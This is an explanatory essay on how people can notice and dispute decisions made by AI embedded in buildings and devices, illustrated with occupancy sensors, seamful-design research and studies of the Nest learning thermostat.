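# Noticing and contesting decisions made by AI built into buildings, transport and cities

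## How an interface disappears, and what it takes to contest a decision

Embedded AI is software that senses, infers and acts through a building, a vehicle or a piece of street equipment, usually without a screen for the people it affects. It dims lights, adjusts heating, opens doors or keeps them shut, and picks out cars and faces on camera. The operator is the landlord, shop, employer, utility or public authority that runs the system and is responsible for it. An affected person is anyone a decision acts on, including people who never chose the system and do not know it is there. Contestability is the degree to which a system lets people dispute its decisions, design or use, and responds when they do. A door that stays shut is much harder to contest than a refusal on a website, which arrives as text, often with an address or a button underneath.

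### A room goes dark

The lights in an office can go out after a quarter of an hour while someone sits there alone, reading. *Wireless Sensors for Lighting Energy Savings*, a US Department of Energy fact sheet from the Better Buildings Solution Center, describes the usual mechanism. A passive infrared sensor contains a thin film that generates electricity when heat reaches it. When a warm body moves across the room, the signal changes and the sensor sends a pulse to a controller. If the sensor detects no movement for a set time, the controller treats the room as empty and switches off the light. These sensors detect someone walking in far better than someone typing.

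The occupant can perceive very little of this. A small device on the ceiling or wall senses movement within about 15 feet and needs a clear line of sight, but neither limit is apparent from a desk. The controller, which is out of sight, mistakenly infers that nobody is there because nothing has moved. The threshold, in this case a time delay, then runs down silently.

Somebody chose that delay, and both short and long delays have drawbacks. In one study of office workstations that the fact sheet cites, motion-controlled lighting saved 22% of energy with a 30-minute delay, 32% with 10 minutes and 46% with one minute. But occupants tend to be dissatisfied when delays are very short. *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026) notes that a longer delay avoids shutting things off while someone is reading quietly, but keeps lights and ventilation running after people leave. The fact sheet suggests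 starting at 10 minutes and lengthening the delay if occupants ask, which assumes they know that there is a delay and whom to ask.

The lights going out is the only step everyone notices, though darkness alone could equally mean a power cut or a timer. In the last step, a networked controller may log the room as vacant, and the same signal may also turn down the heating. The person reading in the room can't see that the log wrongly lists it as empty. Interviews in *Occupant Privacy Perception, Awareness, and Preferences in Smart Office Environments* (2022) found that people in one such building were often unaware of what it collected and what it inferred from the data, while their consent was merely implicit.

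Newer systems add steps between the sensor and the decision. Chae and Son tested a design in which a microphone unit turns each second of sound into a short list of numbers, and a server reads hours of those numbers to judge whether anyone is present. Attacks on the numbers recovered at most 1% of spoken words but identified the speaker among 40 people in 69 to 77% of utterances. A record kept to show whether a room is in use could therefore also show who was in it, although some variants of the design cut the identification rate to between 38 and 55%.

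*Experimental Study on Surveillance Video-Based Indoor Occupancy Measurement for Occupant-Centric Control* (Qaisar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used surveillance video from a laboratory in Beijing to count the people in a room. The software discards any detection of a person that falls below a fixed confidence level, and a language model then revises doubtful counts. The best version reached an accuracy of 0.88 against manual labels, and in a simulated building it cut energy for heating, cooling and ventilation by about 18%. When such a system misses people, it can turn the heating down while they are still in the room. Because the temperature changes slowly, they may not feel cold until an hour later, when they have little reason to suspect that a camera was involved.

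### Three meanings of "invisible"

Designers once set out, for good reasons, to make computers disappear. The best-known version of this idea comes from Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. In a 1991 magazine article, *The Computer for the 21st Century*, he argued that people stop noticing whatever they have learned well enough, as a passer-by reads a street sign without deciding to. "A good tool is an invisible tool," he wrote in *The World is Not a Desktop* (1993). Someone wearing eyeglasses looks at the world, not at the glasses. Weiser added that tools are invisible only within a context of use, not in themselves.

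Eyeglasses, however, decide nothing, and the person who looks through them is the person they serve. A lighting controller also serves an operator with an electricity bill. Weiser's own examples already included this other kind of machine: computers in thermostats and light switches, and laboratory doors that opened only to the right badge wearer. He saw a danger in it, too, and warned that hundreds of networked sensing computers in every room could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy". His safeguard was cryptography. That keeps private data from outsiders but does nothing for someone whose badge the door rejects. (He later called seamlessness a misleading goal and asked for "beautiful seams", as Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, recount; a seam is a point where a system's limits, uncertainty or joins can show.)

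The word "invisible" covers at least three different conditions here.

A thing can go unnoticed because it is familiar. In *Seeing the Invisible*, Heer and Khooshabeh remark that a difference of about three inches in the height of their campus's card readers separated visible from invisible technology. Some readers sat just below waist height, so people unlocked doors by walking past with the card in a pocket. Others sat at chest height, so people had to take the card out and think about it.

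A device can also be physically hidden, or so plain that nobody notices it. In a US survey, *Exploring Smart Commercial Building Occupants' Perceptions and Notification Preferences* (2023), people noticed cameras more often than any other device at work, and energy sensors least often among the sensors. Heer and Khooshabeh argue against taking "invisible interface" literally, because hiding the device removes the feedback and control that people need.

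A system can also make decisions without telling anyone. This condition matters most for contesting a decision, and it can hold even when the equipment is in plain view. An office worker may see a camera every day without learning that it now counts people to control the heating. Failures do not reliably reveal the system either. A power cut makes people think about the grid, but a controller that darkens an occupied room is working as built.

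### What a screen used to supply

*Making Sense of Sensing Systems* (Bellotti, Back and colleagues, 2002) identifies what users lose when a system has no screen. It draws on sociologists' studies of conversation, in which people constantly signal that they are listening or have misunderstood, and poses five questions that a person must be able to answer to get something done with a system. Desktop software makes the answers so clear that its designers rarely have to think about the questions. The last column below applies them to the dark office.

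| Question | Desktop computer | Office with a motion sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Address: how do I direct something to the system? | Keyboard and mouse | By moving, whether I mean to or not |
| Attention: how do I know it is attending to me? | Flashing cursor | The lights are still on |
| Action: how do I get it to do what I want? | Menus and icons | Movement keeps the lights on; no gesture lengthens the delay |
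| Alignment: how do I know it is doing the right thing? | Text appears, a progress bar moves | I find out when it does the wrong thing |
| Accident: how do I avoid or undo mistakes? | Cancel and undo | I wave, or use a wall switch if there is one |

Under "address" they also raise the problem of how to avoid addressing the system, which hardly exists with a desktop computer. One prototype they discuss tracked people at a conference whenever they came within range, without reminding them. A research laboratory in Europe did better with its video links by placing a monitor beside each camera in public areas, so that anyone on camera could see themselves. On accidents, they require that a mistake be visible in time for someone to act on it. The designers of two of the prototypes they reviewed had not mentioned the possibility of error.

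The framework is limited because it comes from interface design and is built around a user who wants the system to do something. The reader in the office gave no command, so there was no command to misunderstand. For people in that position, the more useful question is how to dispute what the system did.

### What a successful challenge needs

The idea of contesting a decision comes up often, but people disagree about what it means. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed it in response to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics, under which people must be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Some submitters treated contestability as a principle in its own right, even a democratic right, while others saw it as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy. They broadly agreed that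 it protects individuals against a more powerful decision-maker, and many wanted it to be enforceable and to end in redress.

Most submissions also assumed that people would contest AI decisions through the procedures that already exist for human ones, starting with a complaint to the organisation and then going to an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Few considered building a way to object into the system itself, and none described in detail how a person would lodge an objection. As Lyons and colleagues point out, academics and companies wrote most of the submissions, so the study is weak evidence of what the public wants. The procedures it describes also suit decisions sent by letter much better than decisions people encounter when the lights go out or a door won't open.

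The submissions do yield an order of events, from learning of the decision to receiving a new one. Two other works help to fill it in. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980–81), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a classic of the sociology of law, hold that a person must first perceive an injury, then turn it into a grievance, and only then make a claim. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists the points at which challenges to algorithms fail. Put together, they suggest that a successful challenge needs the following, in this order:

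1. notice, meaning information that reaches the person and tells them a system is present or has decided something;
2. knowledge of who the operator is;
3. enough of a reason to dispute the decision;
4. a way to object while objecting can still change something;
5. a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision;
6. a remedy, such as a new decision or compensation;
7. correction of the system, so that the next person does not meet the same error.

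Each step depends on the ones before it. A generous compensation scheme doesn't help a person who thinks the light went out because the bulb failed. A visitor who knows that a sensor was at fault, but not whether the tenant, the landlord or a contractor runs it, doesn't know where to send the complaint. A receptionist who receives the complaint may agree with it but have no access to the settings.

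The third step is harder than it looks, because an explanation of a decision doesn't by itself give someone grounds to object to it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain why in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A system estimates a probability from the data it holds and acts when the estimate passes a threshold set by the operator. The resulting decision may differ from what accurate data and a sound estimate would support, or it may follow correctly from both and still be wrong about the person affected. For example, if nine in ten rooms without movement for 15 minutes are empty, the controller's conclusion that such a room is empty is reasonable, even though it is wrong when the reader is still at the desk.

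A reader whose room was logged as vacant would win by showing that they were there, a fact the sensor didn't record, but would get nowhere by complaining that the sensor was faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact neglected overruling evidence and count it as the strongest ground for reversal. Incorrect input data is another good ground. The standard techniques for explaining AI, by contrast, mostly show that the model errs somewhere *near* a person's case. With embedded AI, overruling evidence also doesn't last. Once the reader has gone home, the log still lists the room as vacant and nothing contradicts it.

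In Stewart's survey of 168 legal and regulatory cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, and a single researcher did all the coding. In six cases against online platforms, challengers had full access to the evidence but still lost because US law shields platforms from liability. A more important finding may be that only about 7% of the cases were mainly about people not knowing why a decision had gone against them. Stewart suggests that such failures may never reach a court, as Felstiner and colleagues' account would also predict.

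In one Australian welfare scheme, only the last step was missing. For four years the government used an automated system, now known as robodebt, that matched benefit payments against tax returns and sent people demands for money. Lyons and colleagues recount that people could appeal, and that a tribunal overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole system. The government kept using the system. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. By then, thousands of people had come under financial pressure, and many of them had never contested the demand.

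### Overrides, appeals and oversight

An override immediately stops or reverses a decision without anyone's permission. The reader who waves an arm at the ceiling to bring the lights back is using one. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the wave is closer to "recourse" than to contestation, because the reader accepts the rule and makes the movement it requires. The delay before the lights switch off stays the same, and the operator does not find out about the problem. Some installations give occupants part of the control by having them switch the lights on by hand and using the sensor only to switch them off.

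An appeal is a request for someone with authority to reconsider a decision. It can correct a record or change a setting, but it is far too slow to help a person sitting in the dark. Many of the Australian submissions called for human review, in which a person checks an automated result before or after it takes effect, though some raised concerns about tired or complacent reviewers and the number of cases. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) raises the question of whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision again. European data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions.

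Oversight does not depend on someone complaining. Regulators, auditors or the operator's own staff examine how the system treats everyone, and can find patterns, such as discrimination, that no single person can see. Overrides and appeals cannot replace oversight. Lyons and colleagues cite a finding by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that governments have pointed to their appeals processes as a reason to resist oversight and reform.

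Who can use any of these depends largely on their relation to the system. The Better Buildings fact sheet refers to a delay "set by the user", who in practice is whoever manages the building. Someone who buys a device for their own home has the manual and the settings, and can take it off the wall. An employee can ask the facilities office. A visitor can use the wall switch, if there is one. A passer-by usually has no controls and may have no right to be heard, because a person needs "standing" to appeal, as *Designing for Contestation* notes. Several Australian submissions proposed letting more people appeal through class actions or representatives, and the Victorian information commissioner's office wanted to include people whom a system might affect in the future. Without such a right, a passer-by can only stay out of the sensor's range, which requires knowing where it ends.

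## Seamful design: showing where a system is uncertain or limited

Most sensors give no sign of where their range ends or how often they are wrong. Seamful design means deliberately showing some of these limits so that people can use them or allow for them. It grew out of Weiser's objection to seamlessness in talks in 1994 and 1995. Chalmers and MacColl report his view that making things seamless amounts to making everything the same, which is easy, while it is hard to let each thing be itself alongside other things.

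Weiser's own example was office software. When developers merged a paint program with a text editor, one tool usually dominated and the other lost what made it useful. He wanted people to be able to paint a few letters, run search-and-replace on the painted words, and then wash colour over the result.

Chalmers and MacColl, computer scientists at the University of Glasgow, carried the argument over to sensors in 2003. Cameras, satellite receivers and ultrasonic trackers all have limited resolution and lose their connections, and no budget removes every flaw. A mobile phone already handles this sensibly. The bars on its screen show signal strength, so a caller can walk to a better spot. The handover from one radio cell to the next stays hidden, because hardly anyone needs to know about it. (Some phones could display the current cell, and one of the two authors had switched that on.)

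### Exact points for uncertain positions

Their main test case was a shared visit to the Mackintosh Interpretation Centre, an exhibition in Glasgow. One visitor walked around the room with a handheld computer, a second moved through a virtual-reality model of the same room, and a third used web pages and a map. All three could talk over an audio link and see each other's positions.

The two online visitors had exact positions because the software put them wherever they moved or clicked. An ultrasonic system located the visitor in the room less precisely, because its signals bounced off the ceiling, a partial wall divided the space, and many surfaces reflected sound. In tests, half of its estimates were within 0.52 m of the true position, and 95% were within 1.83 m. The display still showed this visitor as an exact point, like the others, and the point sometimes jumped by up to 2 m.

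Chalmers and MacColl call their own design "excessively seamless" because it showed uncertain positions as points, as if they were as precise as positions in virtual reality. Visitors soon found that the points were less accurate than they looked. Chalmers and MacColl suggest that a shaded area might have served visitors better.

Visitors coped mostly by talking. The person in the room could see a long wall of panels on an artist's life, while the other two saw one year at a time. The positions were too coarse to point to a particular panel, so the visitors guided each other by naming the year, which they stressed and repeated far more than people in an ordinary museum would. One virtual-reality visitor ran his figure back and forth so the others could find him on their maps. He needed this "wiggle" less because of sensor error than because the maps were too small in scale to show a wave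 of the hand.

The trials lasted about an hour each, so they provide little evidence about long-term use. The repairs also depended on an open audio link and on companions who wanted to help, and someone a heating controller fails to detect has neither.

A second project, the street game *Can You See Me Now?*, ran for six and a half hours over two days in Sheffield in 2001. Three professional performers ran through the city chasing members of the public, who moved around an online map. Satellite positioning misplaced the runners by an estimated 12.4 m on average, and by as much as 106 m. On the first day the runners struggled to catch many players. By the second day they had learned where reception was good, and they waited for players to enter open spaces where the runners' positions updated quickly.

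The 214 online players made no allowance for these errors. They survived for between 13 seconds and 50 minutes, whereas the runners had two days to compare notes. Embedded AI tends to produce a similar imbalance, since an operator's staff can watch a system for months and learn where it fails, while a visitor may encounter it once. This is a good reason to show seams deliberately, because the people with the least time to discover them are often the ones who need to know about them.

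### Four ways to present a doubtful inference

Chalmers and MacColl list four policies for presenting uncertain information, which they credit to their colleague Steve Benford. A pessimistic display shows only what is known to be correct, an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct, a cautious one shows the uncertainty explicitly, and an opportunistic one exploits it. They don't give an example from a building, where the differences are easy to see.

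Suppose an office has a presence sensor and a small panel on the wall. The software estimates an 80% chance that the room is empty and is about to cut the heating. If that estimate is well calibrated, somebody is in the room in 20 out of 100 such cases. Because the room is four times as likely to be empty as occupied, cutting the heating is worthwhile on average if the operator considers chilling an occupant less than four times as bad as wasting an hour of heating. The occupant probably had no say in how the operator weighs the two.

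Under the pessimistic policy, the panel can't call the room empty, because nobody knows that it is. It could accurately display "No movement since 14:10", or display nothing. But if the controller still turns the heating off based on the 80% estimate, the panel leaves out the inference that is about to make someone cold. A stricter designer would apply the same policy to the heating and leave it on until the software had better evidence, which would use more energy.

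The optimistic panel displays "Room empty, heating off". Anyone sitting at the desk can see that this is false, which is somewhat useful because they learn what the system inferred and that it was wrong. They don't learn that the estimate was uncertain. A facilities manager who reads the log a week later doesn't learn this either, and can't see that someone was in the room.

A cautious panel might display "Probably empty (80%), heating goes down in 10 minutes". The Glasgow team had started to implement this policy, drawing positions as areas and mapping estimated accuracy. In the office, though, the countdown matters more than the percentage, because anyone who can read the panel already knows that the room is occupied. The percentage is more useful to the facilities manager, who could search the log for times when the heating was cut on a weak estimate.

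The opportunistic policy is the hardest to define. Chalmers and MacColl had in mind displays that might be deliberately jarring, so that people pause or reflect. At 99% confidence that the office is empty, the system would cut the heating, but at 80% the panel would light up and display a question asking whether anyone is there. An occupant the sensor had missed could then touch the panel to keep the heating on. People also exploit uncertainty for their own ends, as when they blame a weak signal for ending a phone call while the signal is strong.

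All four policies concern what to display, not what the heating does. A cautious panel without a button would tell people exactly when the room will start to get cold but give them no way to prevent it. Chalmers and MacColl also don't think designers should always invite people to adapt a system to their own purposes. They expect this to be a bad choice where interaction has to be consistent for legal, medical or educational reasons.

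### Seams in AI systems

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) brought seamful design into explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a result. The paper defines a seam as a mismatch between what people assumed when they designed and developed a system and the reality in which others use it. This is broader than a sensor's margin of error. A heating system with a flawless presence sensor would still have a seam if the office moved to night shifts and the heating schedule assumed daytime work.

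In their example, Ahmed, a good customer, applies to his bank for a loan, and an AI system rejects him. Nadia, the loan officer, checks the factors that the system weighed and finds nothing odd. But the system was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have at most three active loans. A change in regulation raised the limit to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. Nadia can learn from a standard explanation why the system rejected him, but not what it failed to take into account. If she knew about the outdated limit, she could send the case for manual review.

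In the design process that Ehsan and colleagues propose, participants first imagine breakdowns that could happen when the system is in use. They then ask what a developer might do to *cause* each one, a technique borrowed from failure analysis in fields such as nuclear engineering. They look for causes in six stages of the system's life, from data collection to updates, and write down each seam as the gap between an expectation and the reality. Finally, they choose to show the seams that help the user act on the system's recommendation, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to a purpose the designers didn't plan for.

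In the office, the breakdown is that the heating drops while someone is reading. A developer who wanted to cause this would choose a sensor that detects only movement. The expectation is that people in a room move, but in reality some sit still for an hour.

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people in video sessions that averaged 65 minutes. Only one participant knew about seamful design beforehand. The participants came up with 85 seams for the lending scenario and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 arose after deployment, in the input data, the use of the results, or maintenance. This suggests that people can learn the method quickly and that they find many of the seams outside the model.

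The study doesn't establish whether showing seams leads to better decisions. The lending software was fictional, no bank used the resulting designs, and Ehsan and colleagues call their findings "formative rather than evaluative". Participants praised the process, but they had first watched a video on why seams help people, and the recruiters had favoured applicants who seemed motivated. More important for contestability, the "user" throughout is the loan officer. Five loan officers took part, and nobody took part as a rejected applicant. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, later described the group as 43 "real-world AI users", but most of them were designers, researchers, data scientists and product managers.

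Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, tested a working interface. A chatbot presents its reply as one finished block of text, although the underlying model runs again for every word or part of a word. Their browser tool exposes this seam by showing which words the model's intermediate states come closest to and letting people drag a state from one run into another. For example, moving a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the predicted city from Rome to Paris.

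In one comparison, 61 non-experts used either PatchLens or an existing teaching tool. The results were inconclusive on how much they knew afterwards. However, 21 of the 32 people using PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 using the other tool, and the PatchLens group reported lower mental demand. An open seam that people can manipulate may therefore encourage them to experiment, even where a test detects no gain in knowledge. This was a learning exercise with no decision about the participants at stake, so it is only indirect evidence about a heating controller or a locked door.

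### Should technology go unremarked?

Many people would prefer heating that never requires their input. Tolmie, Pycock and colleagues (2002) make a serious case for this preference in *Unremarkable Computing*. One of them took part in the daily life of five households over a year, typically spending several weeks with each, and paid close attention to routines.

Two neighbours in the study, Christine and Louise, walked to school together to collect their children. Whoever left first knocked on the other's door and kept walking. Once, Christine half opened the door without looking to see who was there, went back to what she was doing, and caught up with Louise on the street. They had never discussed the arrangement, but both understood that a knock at three o'clock on a school day meant "I'm leaving now". In another house, an alarm clock rang upstairs at seven while Lucie, a translator, was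 working below. She didn't react, and a little later she called up to her children.

Tolmie and colleagues argue that routines work because nobody has to remark on them or explain them. A system that interrupts a routine to ask about it makes people explain something they had taken for granted. This is a problem for the opportunistic panel, because someone absorbed in a book has to stop reading to explain why they are sitting still, perhaps several times in an afternoon. Some people would rather be cold than keep explaining themselves.

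Yet the same fieldwork gives little support for hiding systems. Everyone in the house can hear Lucie's alarm clock, knows what it is for, and would notice if it failed to ring. Tolmie and colleagues point out that a device can be obvious to the senses and still go unremarked in use, while a computer that nobody can see may be *more* intrusive if it still demands attention. The knock was also a routine both neighbours shared, and neither bothered with it on a day when they came out at the same moment. Office workers seldom have that kind of history with a presence sensor. The study looked at how households dealt with doors and clocks, so it can't show that automated decisions should go unremarked too.

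Heer and Khooshabeh distinguish two kinds of invisibility that people in this dispute tend to conflate. One is the invisibility of familiar tools, such as Weiser's eyeglasses, and the other is that of whole infrastructures, such as the power grid, which most people seldom think about. In their account, a light switch connects the two because people can flip it without thinking and so use the infrastructure behind it. Replacing the switch with a motion sensor keeps the infrastructure out of mind but removes the control that people could operate by hand.

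Heer and Khooshabeh also call invisibility "amoral" because a harmful system can fade from notice as easily as a helpful one. So silence about a system is poor evidence that it treats people well.

### The cost in attention

Every seam shown competes for attention with whatever the person came to do. Participants in the *Seamful XAI* study worried about "seam bloat", in which designers overwhelm users with too many seams. *Sensible AI* (2022) describes some interruption as useful, because effortless interfaces encourage people to accept a system's output without much thought. For example, a doctor looking at a predicted diagnosis might get a prompt to view similar cases that ended in different diagnoses. But the paper also treats overload as a problem that designers have to solve.

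How much a seam distracts people depends partly on where it appears. In the office example, if a wall panel lit up at every 80% estimate, somebody would be in the room for 20 out of every 100 questions. The other 80 would appear in an empty room and bother nobody. If the system sent the same questions to the phone of the person who usually works there, it would interrupt them up to 100 times, mostly after they had left. The wall panel would be better for occupants, though it wouldn't help someone who is asleep or can't see it.

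Inman and Ribes (2019), who traced the debate, think it is a mistake to treat seamful and seamless design as rivals. No system reveals everything, so every designer chooses what to show and what to hide. In *Undoing Seamlessness*, Hengesbach (2022) describes their subject as the "strategic revelation and concealment" of what people and machines do. A mobile phone, for example, shows signal strength but hides handovers between cell towers. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) argues that AI explanations should likewise reveal what helps understanding and conceal what distracts.

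This resolves much of the disagreement with Tolmie and colleagues, because a heating system can run unnoticed on most days and show its uncertainty only when someone is about to lose their heat. It doesn't settle who decides which seams to show. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that when too many seams seem relevant, a team could rank them partly by how well they fit business goals. One of their participants pointed out that a product team and an ethics team may want different things, and asked which would win. A bank has an obvious reason to tell its loan officers about an outdated limit but less reason to tell the applicants it has turned down, and keeping it from them would be "strategic concealment" just as hiding a cell handover is.

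### When knowing about a seam gives someone power

In the cases where seams clearly helped, people could already act. A caller with a weak signal can walk to the window, and the Sheffield runners could choose where to wait. *Seamful Spaces* draws on six years of fieldwork with two distributed science teams to examine how people work creatively across the joins between several infrastructures. The team members were active participants in those systems, rather than people the systems merely acted on.

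Nadia's case is different because she needs authority as well as knowledge. The outdated limit gives her a reason to doubt the rejection, but her power to send Ahmed's application for manual review is what changes his prospects. If Ahmed found out about the limit himself, he would have excellent grounds for an appeal but would still need somebody at the bank to hear it. When Ehsan and colleagues ask whether a seam provides the resources to justify "saying no to the AI", they are thinking of someone with the authority to overrule it.

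Ehsan and Riedl propose judging explanations by their "actionability", meaning what a person can do with the information, including contesting a decision. By that standard, a seam's usefulness depends on who sees it. The 80% on the office panel helps a facilities manager who can change the settings but does almost nothing for a visitor who can't.

A visible seam can therefore supply two of the things a successful challenge needs, notice and a reason to object. It doesn't identify the operator or provide a reviewer, and it may not leave time to act. A passer-by can learn about a camera from a street sign but have no way to stop it, and an interface that announces a blind's movements gives an office worker control only if they can also stop the blind. In *Ethics of Seamless infrastructures*, Ratto (2007) discusses the worry that invisible embedded technologies could "construct passive subjects".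 Making such a system visible without adding controls could leave people better informed but just as passive. It could also help the operator, who can answer a complaint by saying that the panel warned of possible errors.

A button beside the countdown on the office panel would let occupants cancel the heating cut. Pressing it would not change the rule behind the cut, just as waving at a motion sensor doesn't, unless the presses were reported to someone who could change the rule. If a log showed that occupants of one room had cancelled the cut 12 times in a month, the facilities office would have a reason to require stronger evidence before cutting the heating there, or to move the sensor.

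## A learning thermostat in the home

The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the country to use machine learning. It cost $249, when an ordinary programmable model cost $30 to $40. Correcting one of its decisions could also change the rule behind it, unlike pressing the button on the imagined office panel. The Nest had a wall display, which most embedded AI lacks, along with phone and web apps. Its users had usually bought and installed it themselves, so they were unusually well placed to notice its decisions and correct them.

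### How it built a schedule

Two features made decisions. Auto-Schedule recorded which temperatures people chose and when, produced a first schedule after about a week, and kept updating it as people made further adjustments. Auto-Away used a motion sensor in the wall unit. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, Auto-Away treated the home as empty and switched to a more economical temperature that the owner had chosen. Owners could edit the schedule or turn either feature off, but the manufacturer, Nest Labs, did not publish the details of the algorithm.

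For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 US households between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. In each household the researchers looked for the person mainly in charge of the thermostat. Eighteen of these 19 people were men, many worked in software, and in 15 households they were the only person interviewed. The study therefore provides much more evidence about how skilled, interested owners coped with the thermostat than about the people who lived with them.

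Most participants liked the thermostat, largely because it was much easier to control than their old one. They disagreed about how well it learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours. Eight said the learning worked badly. Problems were more common among people who adjusted the temperature to suit what was going on that day.

### Corrections that turn into habits

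One man was content with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His visiting pregnant daughter disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The Nest then added the lower temperature to its daily schedule, and he said he couldn't "train it to make different assumptions."

The software recorded only the temperature and time of the family's override, so it could not distinguish a favour to a guest from a new habit. It used the override as training data, which changed the temperature on later days too.

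Nest Labs deliberately designed its thermostat to learn from users' choices. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), the company's white paper on a redesigned version, describes every interaction as a way for users to communicate which temperature they prefer at that time on that day. The new software also counted a lack of interaction as a sign of satisfaction, and took into account the room temperature and whether anyone was home. The company chose to learn from users because those in early trials were unhappy when the thermostat chose an energy-saving temperature they had never set. When it came with a default schedule, they over-adjusted and wasted more energy than if it had started with none.

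Google, which now sells the thermostats, explains the rules for the third generation and earlier models in *How Nest thermostats learn*. The thermostat is most sensitive in the first week. After that, it takes two similar changes to alter the schedule:

| Similar changes made on | Days that get the new setting |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
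| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

Suppose a guest stays for a weekend, and the host sets the air conditioning to 70°F (21°C) at eight on Friday and Saturday evenings. Under these rules, the thermostat will now cool the house to 70°F at eight every evening. If the host turns the temperature back up on Sunday and Monday, the thermostat treats that as a pattern too and applies it to all seven days. The evenings are warmer again, but any earlier difference between weekday and weekend settings is lost.

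Owners can avoid this in two ways. They can edit the schedule directly, and learning doesn't change those entries, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*. They can also turn off Auto-Schedule. A temperature change then lasts only until the next scheduled one and is never added to the schedule, however often they repeat it. Both options require people to know that turning the dial can change the schedule as well as the current temperature.

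Participants in the 2012 study mostly had to work this out for themselves. One deleted all the temporary changes his thermostat had memorised, and it then stopped learning. He never discovered why and thought it was probably his fault. Another man's thermostat kept switching to its absence setting, Auto-Away, while he and his wife were at home, and they pressed it each time to show that they were in. When Auto-Away later stopped switching on, he suspected that they had pressed the thermostat too often. Months afterwards he decided that it was in a bad place for detecting movement. He mostly had to guess, because the thermostat gave no explanation of its behaviour.

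Some owners also worried about what other people were teaching the device. One set the schedule by hand because he thought his family chose needlessly high or low temperatures and didn't want the thermostat to learn from them. One person's override changes the conditions for everyone else, and this problem is even harder in a shared workplace.

### Wrong about who is at home

Another participant was working at home one afternoon when the room kept getting warmer. At ten past two he found it was about 80°F (27°C), because Auto-Away had switched on while he was there. He set the temperature back to 73°F and turned the feature off. He wasn't certain that this had solved the problem, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out. He regretted disabling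 Auto-Away but left it off, since he expected it to go wrong again.

He noticed the first error because it made him hot. The opposite error, when the thermostat fails to detect that everyone has left, makes nobody uncomfortable. Two months after installing her Nest, one woman discovered that Auto-Away had not switched on for several days during what she called the hottest week, so the air conditioning had been cooling an empty house. The same failure wasted energy at some point in four of the ten diary households. All ten households recorded when they came and went, and sent the researchers weekly screenshots of the Energy History, which shows when the heating and cooling ran. A household that did neither would have been less likely to notice the error.

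### Three proposals

Yang and Newman doubt that more sensors or better models would solve these problems, because some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They propose three directions for design instead.

Exception flagging would let people mark adjustments the thermostat should ignore, while it kept learning from the rest. The host in the example might set 70°F and press a button for "just this weekend". Yang and Newman think this would be simple to build but hard to design well, because people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception. A guest expected for the weekend might stay for a month. Exceptions could be easier to identify afterwards, but the designer would have to decide when to ask, and many people won't want to review old temperature changes.

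Incidental intelligibility means explaining the system in small pieces, as part of things people are doing anyway. Few participants wanted to understand the learning unless something had gone wrong. On the Saturday evening, for example, the display could warn the host that a second similar change would alter all seven days. The host could read the warning in a second or two while still at the dial.

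Constrained engagement is a design approach in which a thermostat requires some thoughtful input, since only the household knows that five guests are coming to dinner, but not much, because a home may eventually contain dozens of such devices. Yang and Newman think the Nest mostly achieved this balance. One participant saw in his Energy History that the air conditioning was running for ten or more hours a day. After he raised the setting by one degree, the air conditioning ran for six or seven.

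The study tested none of the three, and it left open how to get people to label exceptions and whether they would bother. Yang and Newman caution against applying their findings directly to lighting or security systems. They also noticed that other members of the household often used the Nest like an ordinary thermostat, and a flag for exceptions is little help to someone who doesn't know that the thermostat learns.

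### A year later

For *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi returned to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they had installed the thermostat and interviewed 15 people. Many couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the Energy History. Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention in order to save energy. One man, who hadn't checked for about a year, said he had faith in the thermostat because it was computerised and fancy, and lit up when he put his hand near it.

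The interviewers asked everyone to look at their current settings, and five people in four households found that the thermostat was not working as they had believed. One couple thought it sensed when they were home and adjusted itself, but one of their two thermostats had no schedule. On a Friday, another man had seen on his phone that the house was in away mode and assumed it would stay that way, but the thermostat ran the air conditioning over the weekend with nobody there.

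The man who had walked past his sensor every hour was also among the five. By then he said the thermostat didn't need him to "babysit it". When he went away for a weekend, he switched it to away mode by hand, but he had never changed that mode's temperature from 80°F. His normal schedule let the house reach 85°F during the day, so away mode made the air conditioning work harder.

Yang and colleagues conclude that none of these people would have noticed the problems without the interviews. The group is small, and fewer than half of the original households took part, but the finding is a problem for software that treats inaction as satisfaction, because people who have stopped paying attention also make few changes.

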